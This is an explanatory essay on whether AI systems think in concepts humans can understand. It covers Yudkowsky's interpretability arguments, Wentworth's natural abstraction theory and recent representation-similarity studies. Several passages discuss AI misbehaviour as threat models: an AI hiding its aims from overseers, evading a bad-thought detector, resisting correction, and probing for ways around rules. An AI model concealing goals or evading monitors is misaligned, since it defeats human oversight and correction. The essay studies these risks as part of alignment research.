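# The alienness of AI thinking and the limits of human concepts for understanding it

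## What did Yudkowsky claim, and what depends on it?

In AI safety research, the alienness of AI thinking is the idea that an AI may think in concepts that people do not use and might be unable to understand. A concept here is a category or quantity that a mind uses to sort things and predict what they will do, whether or not it has a word for it. "Apple", "debt" and "easy to understand" are human concepts. The whole set of concepts a system uses to model the world is its internal ontology. If an AI's internal ontology were very different from the human one, people could have trouble telling the AI what they want and working out what it was doing.

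The worry applies with some force to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers usually train further to act as assistants. Nobody writes a language model's concepts in by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The finished network encodes each input, such as a sentence, as another list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by studying these internal numbers.

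Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the idea most bluntly in 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. Items 25 to 33 deal with interpretability. In item 25, he writes that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices". In item 27, he argues that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it towards bad thoughts that the detector misses. Item 33, the last of the group, makes the strongest claim.

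### What item 33 says

Yudkowsky writes there that the AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He says nobody knows what GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is thinking, partly because its matrices are opaque and partly because their contents are "very likely, incredibly alien" and "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking", even for someone who could see past the numbers.

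Yudkowsky is claiming that the network is opaque, that its concepts differ from ours, and that they would not translate into ours even if we could read them. Some of these claims could be true without the others. If the network were only opaque, better instruments might be enough, just as opening a sealed envelope may reveal a letter in plain English. Different concepts would also be manageable if they could be translated, since people can usually explain a foreign word in a sentence or two. The third claim is the most serious because, if it is true, better instruments will not help much.

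The item also has two subjects, "the AI" in general and GPT-3 in particular, and evidence about one may tell us little about the other. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that just as nobody would study an image classifier from the 2010s to learn which algorithms a language model runs, nobody should assume that findings about any language model carry over to AGI. By this argument, neither an alien GPT-3 nor a language model with thoroughly human concepts would settle whether a superintelligence must be alien.

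### The warning of 2008

The argument behind item 33 is much older. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, tries to explain why people misjudge minds unlike their own. It starts from genetics. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 has the complete adaptation. Evolution can therefore build complex adaptations only from genes that nearly everyone already has, which is why all humans share the same basic mental equipment and hardly notice it.

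For most of human history, every powerful intelligence that a person met was another human. The easiest way to predict one was to imagine yourself in its place, using your own brain as the model. People make the mistake of using the same method on minds that are not human. Yudkowsky's example is the bug-eyed monster on old science fiction magazine covers, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant insect would want her, and treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman that didn't depend on the viewer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this error the mind projection fallacy.

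Yudkowsky also cites experimental support from a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil. Subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described someone in one place doing one task at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. These readers made the same error, though to a lesser degree.

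All this makes a good case for distrusting intuition, but a weaker one for thinking that AI minds will be alien. Yudkowsky pictures a huge map of possible minds, with all of humanity in one tiny circle, and concludes that any two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He is right to say only that they "might", because we can't infer from the size of the map where a particular training method will land on it.

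### Can two minds share the facts and not the concepts?

Item 33 seems to be in tension with two earlier items in the same list. In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that a question like "what is the environment really like?" has more or less one answer, and that training pushes a system towards it. When a system holds a wrong belief, "reality hits back", and the next training step corrects whatever produced the bad prediction. Goals get no such correction, since a system can have almost any goal and still predict well. Item 22 adds that a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all, and that alignment has no such core. Yudkowsky uses both items to argue that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. But if the world pushes every capable mind towards the same answers, it is unclear why an AI's thoughts should be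 so strange.

One possible answer is that training corrects the predictions without changing the vocabulary. For example, two surveyors might record the position of every house in a town, one by its distances east and north of a tower, the other by its distance and bearing from the tower. Both records are accurate, but to find out whether a house is within a mile of the tower, the second surveyor reads one number while the first has to add two squares. Each record can be translated into the other's vocabulary, though the same category may take longer to express in one than in the other. With two numbers per house, the extra length doesn't matter. With many thousands of numbers, and categories built on other categories, the translation could be too long to be useful.

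A system can get the right answer without the human concept, as a 1996 chess game shows. That February, IBM's computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue found the move by searching through an enormous number of positions and scoring them by a fairly crude rule. It had no learned feel for a loose pawn formation, the kind of intuition that might have suggested the move to Kasparov.

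However, a footnote to the same page gives a possible counterexample. Today's strongest chess programs add a neural network that evaluates a position without looking ahead, and removing it makes them play worse. Yudkowsky and Soares think the network has probably learned something like Kasparov's sense of pawn structure. Pressure to improve may therefore lead AIs to learn some human concepts.

How far this goes is an open question. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* explores it with a thought experiment in which aliens train a language model on their own internet. Would that model think like the aliens or like our language models? The answer may be both, because all sufficiently powerful thinking may converge on the same structure. Item 22 is close to that view, but only for the methods of reasoning. Two minds could reason by the same methods and still divide the world into different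 things to reason about.

### What would follow if the concepts did not translate

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to find the one difference of belief that would explain most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, and chose item 33. On this reading, Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind will arrive at much the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth then asked what would happen if Yudkowsky were right.

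The argument starts with AI agents that pursue goals and are so much more powerful than humans that humans have no bargaining power. What happens then depends entirely on the agents' goals. The next assumption is that natural abstraction fails so badly that no human concept has a faithful and robust translation into the agents' internal ontology. The translation might, for instance, be too long to fit in the system.

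If this is right, several hopes for aligning AI fail. Nobody could give the AI human values, because it would have no concepts that could represent them, or get it to follow instructions as the speaker meant them, because the words would have no faithful counterpart in its thinking. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, would fail for the same reason, unless the concept is so natural that even a very alien mind would have it (Wentworth lists this as one of Yudkowsky's hopes). An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fit its own category, and might replace people with something easier to maintain. Interpretability, even with more mature methods, would yield rough correlations that break down in new situations.

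As AI systems become more powerful, their ontologies drift further from ours, which makes the problem worse. Disaster occurs when an agent optimizes the world so strongly that the approximate translation between its concepts and ours fails. A clever AI would also foresee the divergence and have a reason to hide its aims until it no longer needed to.

Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world. But if natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts carry over in a fairly short form and all those technical options are available again. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being right about this. That is one researcher's judgement, not a calculation, but it is a substantial probability for a view with those consequences.

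Wentworth admits that the untranslatable case is an exaggeration. In a more realistic version, translations exist but are long, so builders would need very high precision to instil them. One commenter objected that an AI with no grip on human concepts could not read our physics books either. It would have to rebuild science by slow experiment, and it would be bad at manipulating people it did not understand. This objection is fair against the extreme version but much weaker against the milder one, in which an AI might learn "gluon" perfectly well from a textbook and still end up with a slightly wrong version of "harm".

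### Yudkowsky's reply

Replying to Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky said that how much an AI's concepts overlap with ours depends on what they are about. He expects "some noticeable alignments to human ontology" in concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap the more concepts concern actions and what one can do with things, and the least for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up.

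Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand." Easiness is not a feature of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead classify problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, or just distinguish what it can predict from what it cannot. Even for this example, Yudkowsky allows that the concept is perhaps general enough that an AI would have a matching one.

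On this account, human values and corrigibility are both heavily reflective, so the concepts that alignment needs most are the least likely to carry over to an AI. Yudkowsky adds that most people overlook this because they project the category's boundary onto the environment, the same mistake as in the torn dress example.

The line is hard to draw in practice. When a reader asked for examples, someone in the thread replied that "appealing" is reflective and that "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" are not. Another commenter disputed "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may hold that two people were never married, while a neighbour may hold that they were. Another participant defended the claim about values by noting that people care about their own emotional states and about controlling their own futures. A robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount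 of blue in the universe would not need to refer to itself in this way, unless it was blue.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky raises a separate doubt about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if a good translation of that goal exists inside the AI during training. Yudkowsky guessed that this doubt explained more of the disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth thought it didn't, because Wentworth has no faith in that sort of training either. Wentworth hopes to use other techniques, such as finding the search process inside a network and redirecting it. Wentworth also sees the choice of paradigm as still open, and expects roughly one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer before AI takes off.

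Yudkowsky's tone has changed since 2022, when he wrote "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and "nothing that would translate well." In 2024 he described a sliding scale of alienness, with electrons at the familiar end, and made a prediction about particular kinds of concept. He did not call this a change of mind. A comment in a conversation is bound to be more careful than an item in a polemical list, so he may hold the same belief and have included qualifications that he left out in 2022. Either way, the 2024 version is easier to test.

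### How DeepMind's researchers took it

Specialists had disagreed about item 33 from the start. In August 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated every item on the list, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists item 33 among the most controversial, along with items 21 and 22. One researcher agreed with it "for highly intelligent AI". Two called it unclear, one because it depends on the details of the AI and the other because people know too little about how neural networks work. A fourth disagreed, saying the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably true. Some of the team rated a one-line summary that mentions neither GPT-3 nor translation, so the disagreement is mostly about the item's broad first half.

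In the comments, one respondent took a middle position, expecting many alien concepts wherever AI far outdoes people, as with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The respondent thought much of GPT-3's thinking should be translatable, though, because humans are also very good at language. An AI with many alien concepts might also have ordinary ones, such as "am I deceiving the humans", which researchers could look for with interpretability tools. Another commenter thought the team was most likely to be wrong on this item. This commenter argued that plants and body tissues make complex decisions through slow electrical signals, which people either find alien or refuse to call thinking, and that a much faster AI might relate to us as we relate to plants. The comparison requires a very loose sense of "concept".

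### Alien concepts and alien goals

An AI could understand human values without caring about them, as a swindler understands honesty, and much of the fear about AI concerns whether it will care. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that any system that predicts people well will need an efficient account of what people value, since humans are part of its environment, so human values should appear inside it as fairly explicit variables. The commenter saw no reason to think that the AI would adopt those values as its own.

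Yudkowsky and Soares now say much the same. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a system good enough at prediction will know exactly what its operators meant. Their worry is that such a system "won't care what we want, not that it won't know", and they reject the idea of an AI that wrecks the world by misunderstanding its orders. This view is hard to reconcile with the extreme version of Wentworth's argument, in which the operators' meaning cannot get into the system at all. It also means that strange goals are enough for the book's case for disaster, which does not need the third claim of item 33.

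The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on the book, doubts that strange goals are enough either. He first questions how strange they will be. Evolution could not make humans pursue genetic fitness directly, because early humans had no such concept. A language model is exposed to "helpfulness" and "honesty" early in its training on human text, which makes these concepts likelier to shape its motives. Researchers who look inside models often find features that people can understand, though they may be finding these because they are the ones they can recognise. Even so, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current systems would look very alien if we really understood them.

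In the more important part of the reply, Carlsmith grants that AI thinking is strange and considers what follows. He does not contest that small flaws in an AI's goals may well be fatal if it is to optimise the whole future without supervision. But developers can aim lower, at an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue. Such an AI needs motives that rule out certain actions, as an honest person rules out lying, but those motives need not be human-like. Image classifiers, for comparison, make mistakes on doctored pictures that no human would make, yet they are reliable enough for many real uses. Even an AI with some wish for power might not go rogue, because it may also be averse to the means of getting power or afraid of failing.

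Carlsmith still worries about alien motives, because they are harder to predict in new situations and because relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous". Wentworth's argument also still applies to the instruction "follow the instructions safely", which is itself made of human concepts. Carlsmith replies that the AI's version of the rule only has to give acceptable verdicts in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. How far that version can differ from ours depends on how hard the AI looks for ways around the rule, and an AI with long-term goals has a reason to look for them.

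## Would any intelligent system arrive at the concepts people use?

The natural abstraction hypothesis consists of two claims. The first is that a few high-level variables carry nearly all the information about a complicated system that matters for predicting things elsewhere. This is hard to dispute. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only the voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a circuit of logical switches, and still predict what the program will print.

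The second claim is that many kinds of mind will find the same summaries. It could be false even if the first is true, because many sets of summaries might be equally good and each kind of mind might settle on a different one. Yudkowsky seems to reject this second claim in item 33.

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, argues for the second claim using the example of a box of gas. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Soon the observer knows nothing useful about the gas except its total energy, the number of particles and the size of the box, which collisions don't change. A superintelligence couldn't measure the starting state perfectly either, so only an all-knowing being could know more that is useful about the gas than a physics student does.

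For most things, such as cats and windows, the argument differs from the one for a gas because it depends on limits to memory and computing power. In principle a mind could simulate every atom of a cat. But a mouse needs to know only where the cat is and which way it is heading, because the position of each hair has no lasting effect on the mouse. Any system with limited resources therefore has a reason to track the cat and ignore the hairs. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. A handful cannot rule out every other possible meaning, so the baby must have done most of the sorting into categories before hearing the word. This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would share them, because humans also share a brain design.

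### Natural latents

Two minds can make the same predictions but explain what they see differently. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses the example of Alice and Bob, who would give the same odds on any bet. Alice thinks of a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. The die's bias is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly. The question is when Alice can be sure that something in Bob's network corresponds to the bias.

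Wentworth and Lorell's answer is the natural latent. Call two parts of a system X₁ and X₂, and call the latent Λ. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, or P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anything that one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

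For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, is flipped 2,000 times, and the two parts are the first thousand flips and the second thousand. If the coin's true chance of heads is 70%, someone who knows this expects about 700 heads in the second thousand, give or take 15, and would not change that forecast on learning that the first thousand had 720. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition only approximately, because the halves might have 712 and 691 heads, and someone who saw only one of them could usually estimate the true bias to within three percentage points.

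The result of the first flip fails on both counts. We learn little about the bias from knowing that it was heads, so the rest of the first thousand flips still carry plenty of information about the second thousand. The first flip also can't be recovered from the second thousand. If about 700 of those were heads, the best guess is "heads", which will be wrong 30% of the time. The first flip starts with 1 bit of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. After seeing the second thousand flips, about 0.72 bits remain, averaged over all the possible biases.

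Wentworth and Lorell do this calculation for a different variable: whether heads or tails came up more often in the first thousand flips. Knowing the second thousand flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this majority, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within roughly 3 percentage points, so the majority is uncertain for about 6% of possible coins and almost certain for the rest. The majority is therefore nearly redundant. But it does not mediate, because a coin that landed mostly heads could have a bias of 55% or 95%, and the exact count in one half would still help to predict the other.

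### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. They place no other restrictions on Bob's latent. They prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The proof assumes that Alice's latent is redundant, which means it can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always match. Because Bob's latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed, and so are the two answers. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, because otherwise learning one would reveal the other. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

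For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because once Bob knows X₁, it can tell him nothing more about X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ alone must determine her latent. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine it, which gives the redundancy condition.

If Alice is a human and Bob is an AI, this describes a kind of human concept that can be recovered from an alien ontology. However strange the AI's variables are, they determine the human's natural latent for two parts of the world as long as they fully explain the statistical dependence between those parts. If the AI's latent is also natural, the two latents carry the same information.

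The theorem's premises are restrictive, though. Alice and Bob must divide the scene into the same two parts, and a natural latent must exist for those parts, but often none does. Most importantly, Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions about the two parts, although they may disagree about everything else. The AI that worries Yudkowsky predicts much better than we do, so the theorem would apply only where the AI has no advantage, perhaps to coins and apples but not to protein folding.

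The other two conditions can hold approximately. With two parts, someone who knows Bob's latent is uncertain about Alice's by at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the coin example, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about which side won by at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse with more parts, so Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping observations into a few large chunks, such as two batches of 500 die rolls instead of a thousand separate rolls.

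### Different senses and different goals

The theorem assumes that two minds observe the same things, but critics of the hypothesis doubt that different minds will. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, and both explore the same world with the same goals, the first will probably form a concept of blue, and the second will not.

Defenders accept this. They say the hypothesis was always about minds that receive roughly the same information, and nobody expects a person who has never encountered a laptop to have the concept of one. They also think a general intelligence can work around the limits of its senses. People cannot see X-rays but understand them well enough to photograph bones, and some deafblind people can follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Given time and instruments, the system with the black-and-white camera could discover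 wavelengths of light.

A difference in goals is harder to overcome. Suppose two systems can flip the colour of any square on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. System A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white square around the rim and each black square in the middle. Both must use short programs, so neither can have a separate rule for every square. A will learn the concept "top half" and B will learn "rim", even though they see the same board.

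The defenders reply by putting both systems on one board. A now has to predict B, so it needs "rim" as well. This works for any concept that other agents use to change the world, but only if A has a reason to predict B closely. Humans took years to decode the dance honeybees use to tell each other where the flowers are, and only people curious about bees did the work. Similarly, an AI able to learn any human concept might not make the effort.

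The hypothesis now covers minds with similar senses, surroundings, memory limits and goals, and critics say that it is close to the truism that identical minds think alike. That complaint is fair for the loosest version, but defenders can make the more specific claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set. For a spinning gear, speed and temperature are natural, while the speed cubed times the square root of the temperature is not, though anyone could calculate it. Minds with different goals would then pick different concepts from the same set rather than form endless slight variations on each one.

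This claim matters for alignment because, if concepts are discrete, an AI should rarely learn a slightly wrong version of "harm". That was the failure in the milder version of Wentworth's own argument about failed translation. Sceptics guess that any definition loose enough to include windows will also include a vast number of other abstractions, and that which ones a mind notices will depend on its design, training and goals. The theorem can't settle this because it applies to only one choice of parts at a time.

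In 2026 a critic extended the point about senses to science. Our data come from instruments humans built, at scales humans chose. Physicists use different quantities at different scales, and the theories don't always fit together smoothly. Even temperature depends on a decision about which microscopic differences to ignore. If so, AIs that come to resemble each other may be converging only on the world at human scale. This is almost reassuring for systems trained on human writing, because they get our scale along with our data, but it is a reason for caution about later systems that gather their own data.

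### What the mathematics leaves out

Wentworth's earlier theorems had two more basic problems. Researchers who checked them in 2023 found that the main results held only in an infinite limit, for example with infinitely many variables. The world has a finite number of windows, so those results had no bearing on the concept "window". Another result assumed that a small summary of the data exists, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth conceded both points and said the finite case had been harder than expected. The 2025 theorem fixes the first problem, since it works for two finite parts and has explicit error bounds. It does less to fix the second, because Wentworth and Lorell give examples of where natural latents should exist but don't say how common they are in general.

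The 2023 critics also showed that the result can depend on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, either both left or both right. The position of either one reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by their midpoint and the gap between them. Only the midpoint now reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth answers that physics favours descriptions in which each variable belongs to one small region of space, and that any mind's senses will reflect this. The critics were not convinced, since the midpoint is an ordinary variable to use.

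The theorem also doesn't address how hard it is to translate one latent into another. It is about information, which can be present without being usable. An encrypted message determines the original, but nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, Bob's latent might determine Alice's through a function that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Such a translation would satisfy the theorem and still support item 33. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and Wentworth's 2025 update still lists the natural form of representation as an open problem, along with the laws that connect high-level variables to each other.

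Everyday concepts do not fit the definition neatly either. A single atom from a dog could just as well have come from a cat, so "dog" is not redundant at the level of atoms. Requiring only that the dog remain recognisable after the removal of any one atom is far too weak, because one can remove a great many atoms and still recognise it. Researchers have looked for a condition in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The simple version fails because information can be hidden so that it can be recovered from any 2% of the pieces, while a single piece reveals nothing. Numbers are also awkward, because a rug, a sweater and a bottle make three things, but none of them on its own shows that there are three.

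A richer theory may resolve some of this. *Condensation* reviews one by Sam Eisenstat, which has much the same aims as natural latents but allows many latents at once, each attached to the observations it helps to explain. For any group of observations, the theory compares the total information in all the latents attached to the group with the information in the observations themselves. A model scores better when it has less excess. If points fall into four clusters that form two pairs, a model with a variable for each cluster and another for each pair scores well. Two models with no excess for any group agree on each concept when it is taken together with the more general ones above it. A single natural latent is the simplest case. Human concepts also come in layers, such as "spaniel", "dog" and "animal", so this is closer to what a theory of translation needs, though it still assumes that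 both minds describe the same observations.

Some commenters on Wentworth's update think the approach is too simple. One compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. Critics had also complained in 2023 that nobody had run a major experiment after more than three years of work. Wentworth had done only fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Part of the current plan is to train different networks on data from the physical world and see which structures recur. Other researchers have been measuring something similar for their own reasons.

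### Concepts about ourselves

Yudkowsky expects the least overlap in reflective concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's update makes a similar exception for "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness", which may be natural for humans but less so for an AI with a different design. The theorem doesn't help when a concept is about Alice's inner workings and Bob never observes Alice. But an AI does observe humans, so it could still arrive at some of their reflective concepts.

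Suppose two large classes of pupils attempt the same exam question. Each class's failure rate shows how hard the question is, and once we know that, one class's results don't help us predict the other's, as with the coin flips. "Hard for humans" is therefore roughly a natural latent, and an AI that makes the same predictions about exam results as teachers do must have variables that determine how hard a question is for humans. However, the AI would have this concept as a fact about people and might never use it for its own work, so Yudkowsky could still be right about how the AI thinks when it isn't thinking about people.

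Human values can enter an AI's ontology in the same way, which supports the argument that an AI needs a model of them to predict people. People's values affect many separate things, including what they buy, what they punish and what they teach their children. An AI could therefore infer those values from any of several sources, at least where the evidence from different people agrees.

The argument is weaker where people disagree. If two groups were asked whether copying someone's mind and deleting the original would harm that person, one group's answers might be a poor guide to the other's. There might then be no natural latent to translate. Powerful AI is likely to raise many such questions. The same commenter argues that how people's values would develop as they learned and reflected also depends on how human minds work, so an AI with a different design could not just extend those values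 in its own way and expect to reach the same answer as people would.

A capable AI may well also have the concept "seems good to people but is actually bad", because it is useful for predicting what people will approve of. Anyone searching the AI's internals for "good" would have to tell the two concepts apart, but they match in most of the examples people can check.

Even a perfect model of human values would not make the AI share them. Another commenter on the update distinguishes having the concepts from being able to point at them, and thinks a good outcome requires the second. Wentworth hopes to do this by redirecting the AI's search process towards one of the AI's own concepts. One critic doubts that a mind's planning can be separated so cleanly from its goals. The critic imagines editing a person alone on an island to spend 50 years on a single problem in number theory. The person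 would eventually wonder why, and it is hard to remove that question without damaging the curiosity that the problem requires. A defender replied that people can make good plans for goals they don't hold, which suggests that the planning machinery is at least partly separate from the goals. The critic accepted that such an edit might work for ten minutes, and after some hours of thought became a little more hopeful about the 50 years, but still had no method for it.

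## Do trained neural networks come to represent the world alike?

Two networks may encode the same picture as lists of different lengths, say 768 numbers in one and 4,096 in the other, and the fifth number in one list doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. Researchers therefore compare networks by looking at which inputs each one places close together. If both place a photograph of a spaniel near other dogs and far from boats, they group these images in roughly the same way. Representational similarity is the extent to which two networks place the same inputs close together.

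Much of the recent debate depends on one measure of similarity, neighbour overlap. Given 1,024 pictures, researchers list the ten closest to each one in the first network and the ten closest in the second. If two pictures appear on both lists, the overlap is 2/10, or 0.2. The networks' score is the average over all 1,024 pictures. Identical lists would give 1, and two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, because a random list of ten contains about 1% of the other pictures.

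### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond to the pictures and sentences used to train networks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training task and training images. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied much more.

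Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision models received the pictures and the language models received only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is about 16 times the chance level. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

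They also reproduced an earlier finding that language models place colour words at distances that resemble how different the colours look to people. A representation built from which colours appear together in photographs has roughly the same layout.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, a representation that works for many tasks must satisfy more constraints than one that works for a few, so fewer representations qualify. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Third, training favours simple solutions, which makes networks less likely to settle on different complicated ones. Huh and colleagues say the first cause applies only to general-purpose systems, since a network that only predicts protein shapes can use shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. The second assumes that a single best representation exists, which is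 a large part of what critics doubt.

The hypothesis also has a mathematical argument behind it, set in an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data records those events. A network learns by guessing whether two observations occurred close together or came from random moments. To guess as well as possible, it should give observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

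plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b. For example, suppose lightning and thunder each make up 1% of observations, and 0.5% of nearby pairs are lightning with thunder. Chance alone would give 0.01%, so the pair is 50 times as common as chance predicts, and its similarity is log 50, or about 3.9.

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, the picture of lightning has the same probabilities as the description of lightning. A vision network and a language network will then arrive at the same similarities, although neither was trained on any of the other's data.

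This works only if each kind of data captures the world without loss, and real data don't. No description conveys everything about the sight of a total eclipse, and a photograph probably can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that when data lose information, the information shared across kinds of data limits how similar the models' representations can become. In a preliminary test, they found that more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar.

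### The dispute of 2026

Neighbour overlap depends only on the inputs closest to each other. Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Scores on the best known global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), had also seemed to rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher by chance. A network that uses more numbers to represent each input has more ways to match another network by coincidence. Researchers also usually report the best match between layers, so a network with more layers has more chances of a high score.

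To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the similarity above a level that shuffled data rarely reach. Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the correlation between language ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place the inputs.

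*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then questioned how much the agreement about neighbours means. In a pool of 1,024 pictures, both networks may pick the same other vehicle as a car's nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

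When the pool grew to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, so fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. The vision-language score held steady only when the neighbour lists grew with the pool, to 1% of its items.

Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so Koepke and colleagues also tried captions of up to 500 words. The similarity between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures, it reached 83 to 92% of the similarity between vision models. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, it reached only 51 to 58%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network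 share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. The details still partly agree, though, because similarity in how the models rank pictures within a single category reached 77 to 85% of the level between vision models.

They compare the networks to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, such as a tick's world of heat gradients and a bat's world of echoes. This view is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Plato's, but milder, because the worlds overlap in their main categories. A separate result is harder to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, language models stronger than those in the 2024 study were not becoming more similar to vision models, though the earlier trend toward similarity partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction.

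In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. You, Jang and colleagues therefore made a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all 1,024 items with 1,023 links of the smallest possible total length, then counts how many links two networks share. After correction for chance, this score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

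They then required the distances to match as well. Under a rule where a 10% difference in distance cut the credit for a shared neighbour or link by about 60%, only 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the link score remained. A rule ten times stricter left less than 6% of either. The rise in scores with model size also faded, which is more informative because any stricter rule will lower the scores. On this evidence, models converge on which things are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

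In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the four studies had used tests of different strength. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but networks can share neighbours without agreeing on distances. The Platonic hypothesis is that networks agree on distances, but its main evidence concerns neighbours. A pair of networks can easily pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one, so studies of the same models could reach all of the conflicting conclusions.

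Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend. The correction for CKA depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and that level may rise faster with model size than the similarity does. For three sizes of the language model LLaMA, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 (rising) to −0.85 (falling). When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction did not change the trend's direction in any of the four families of language models they tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

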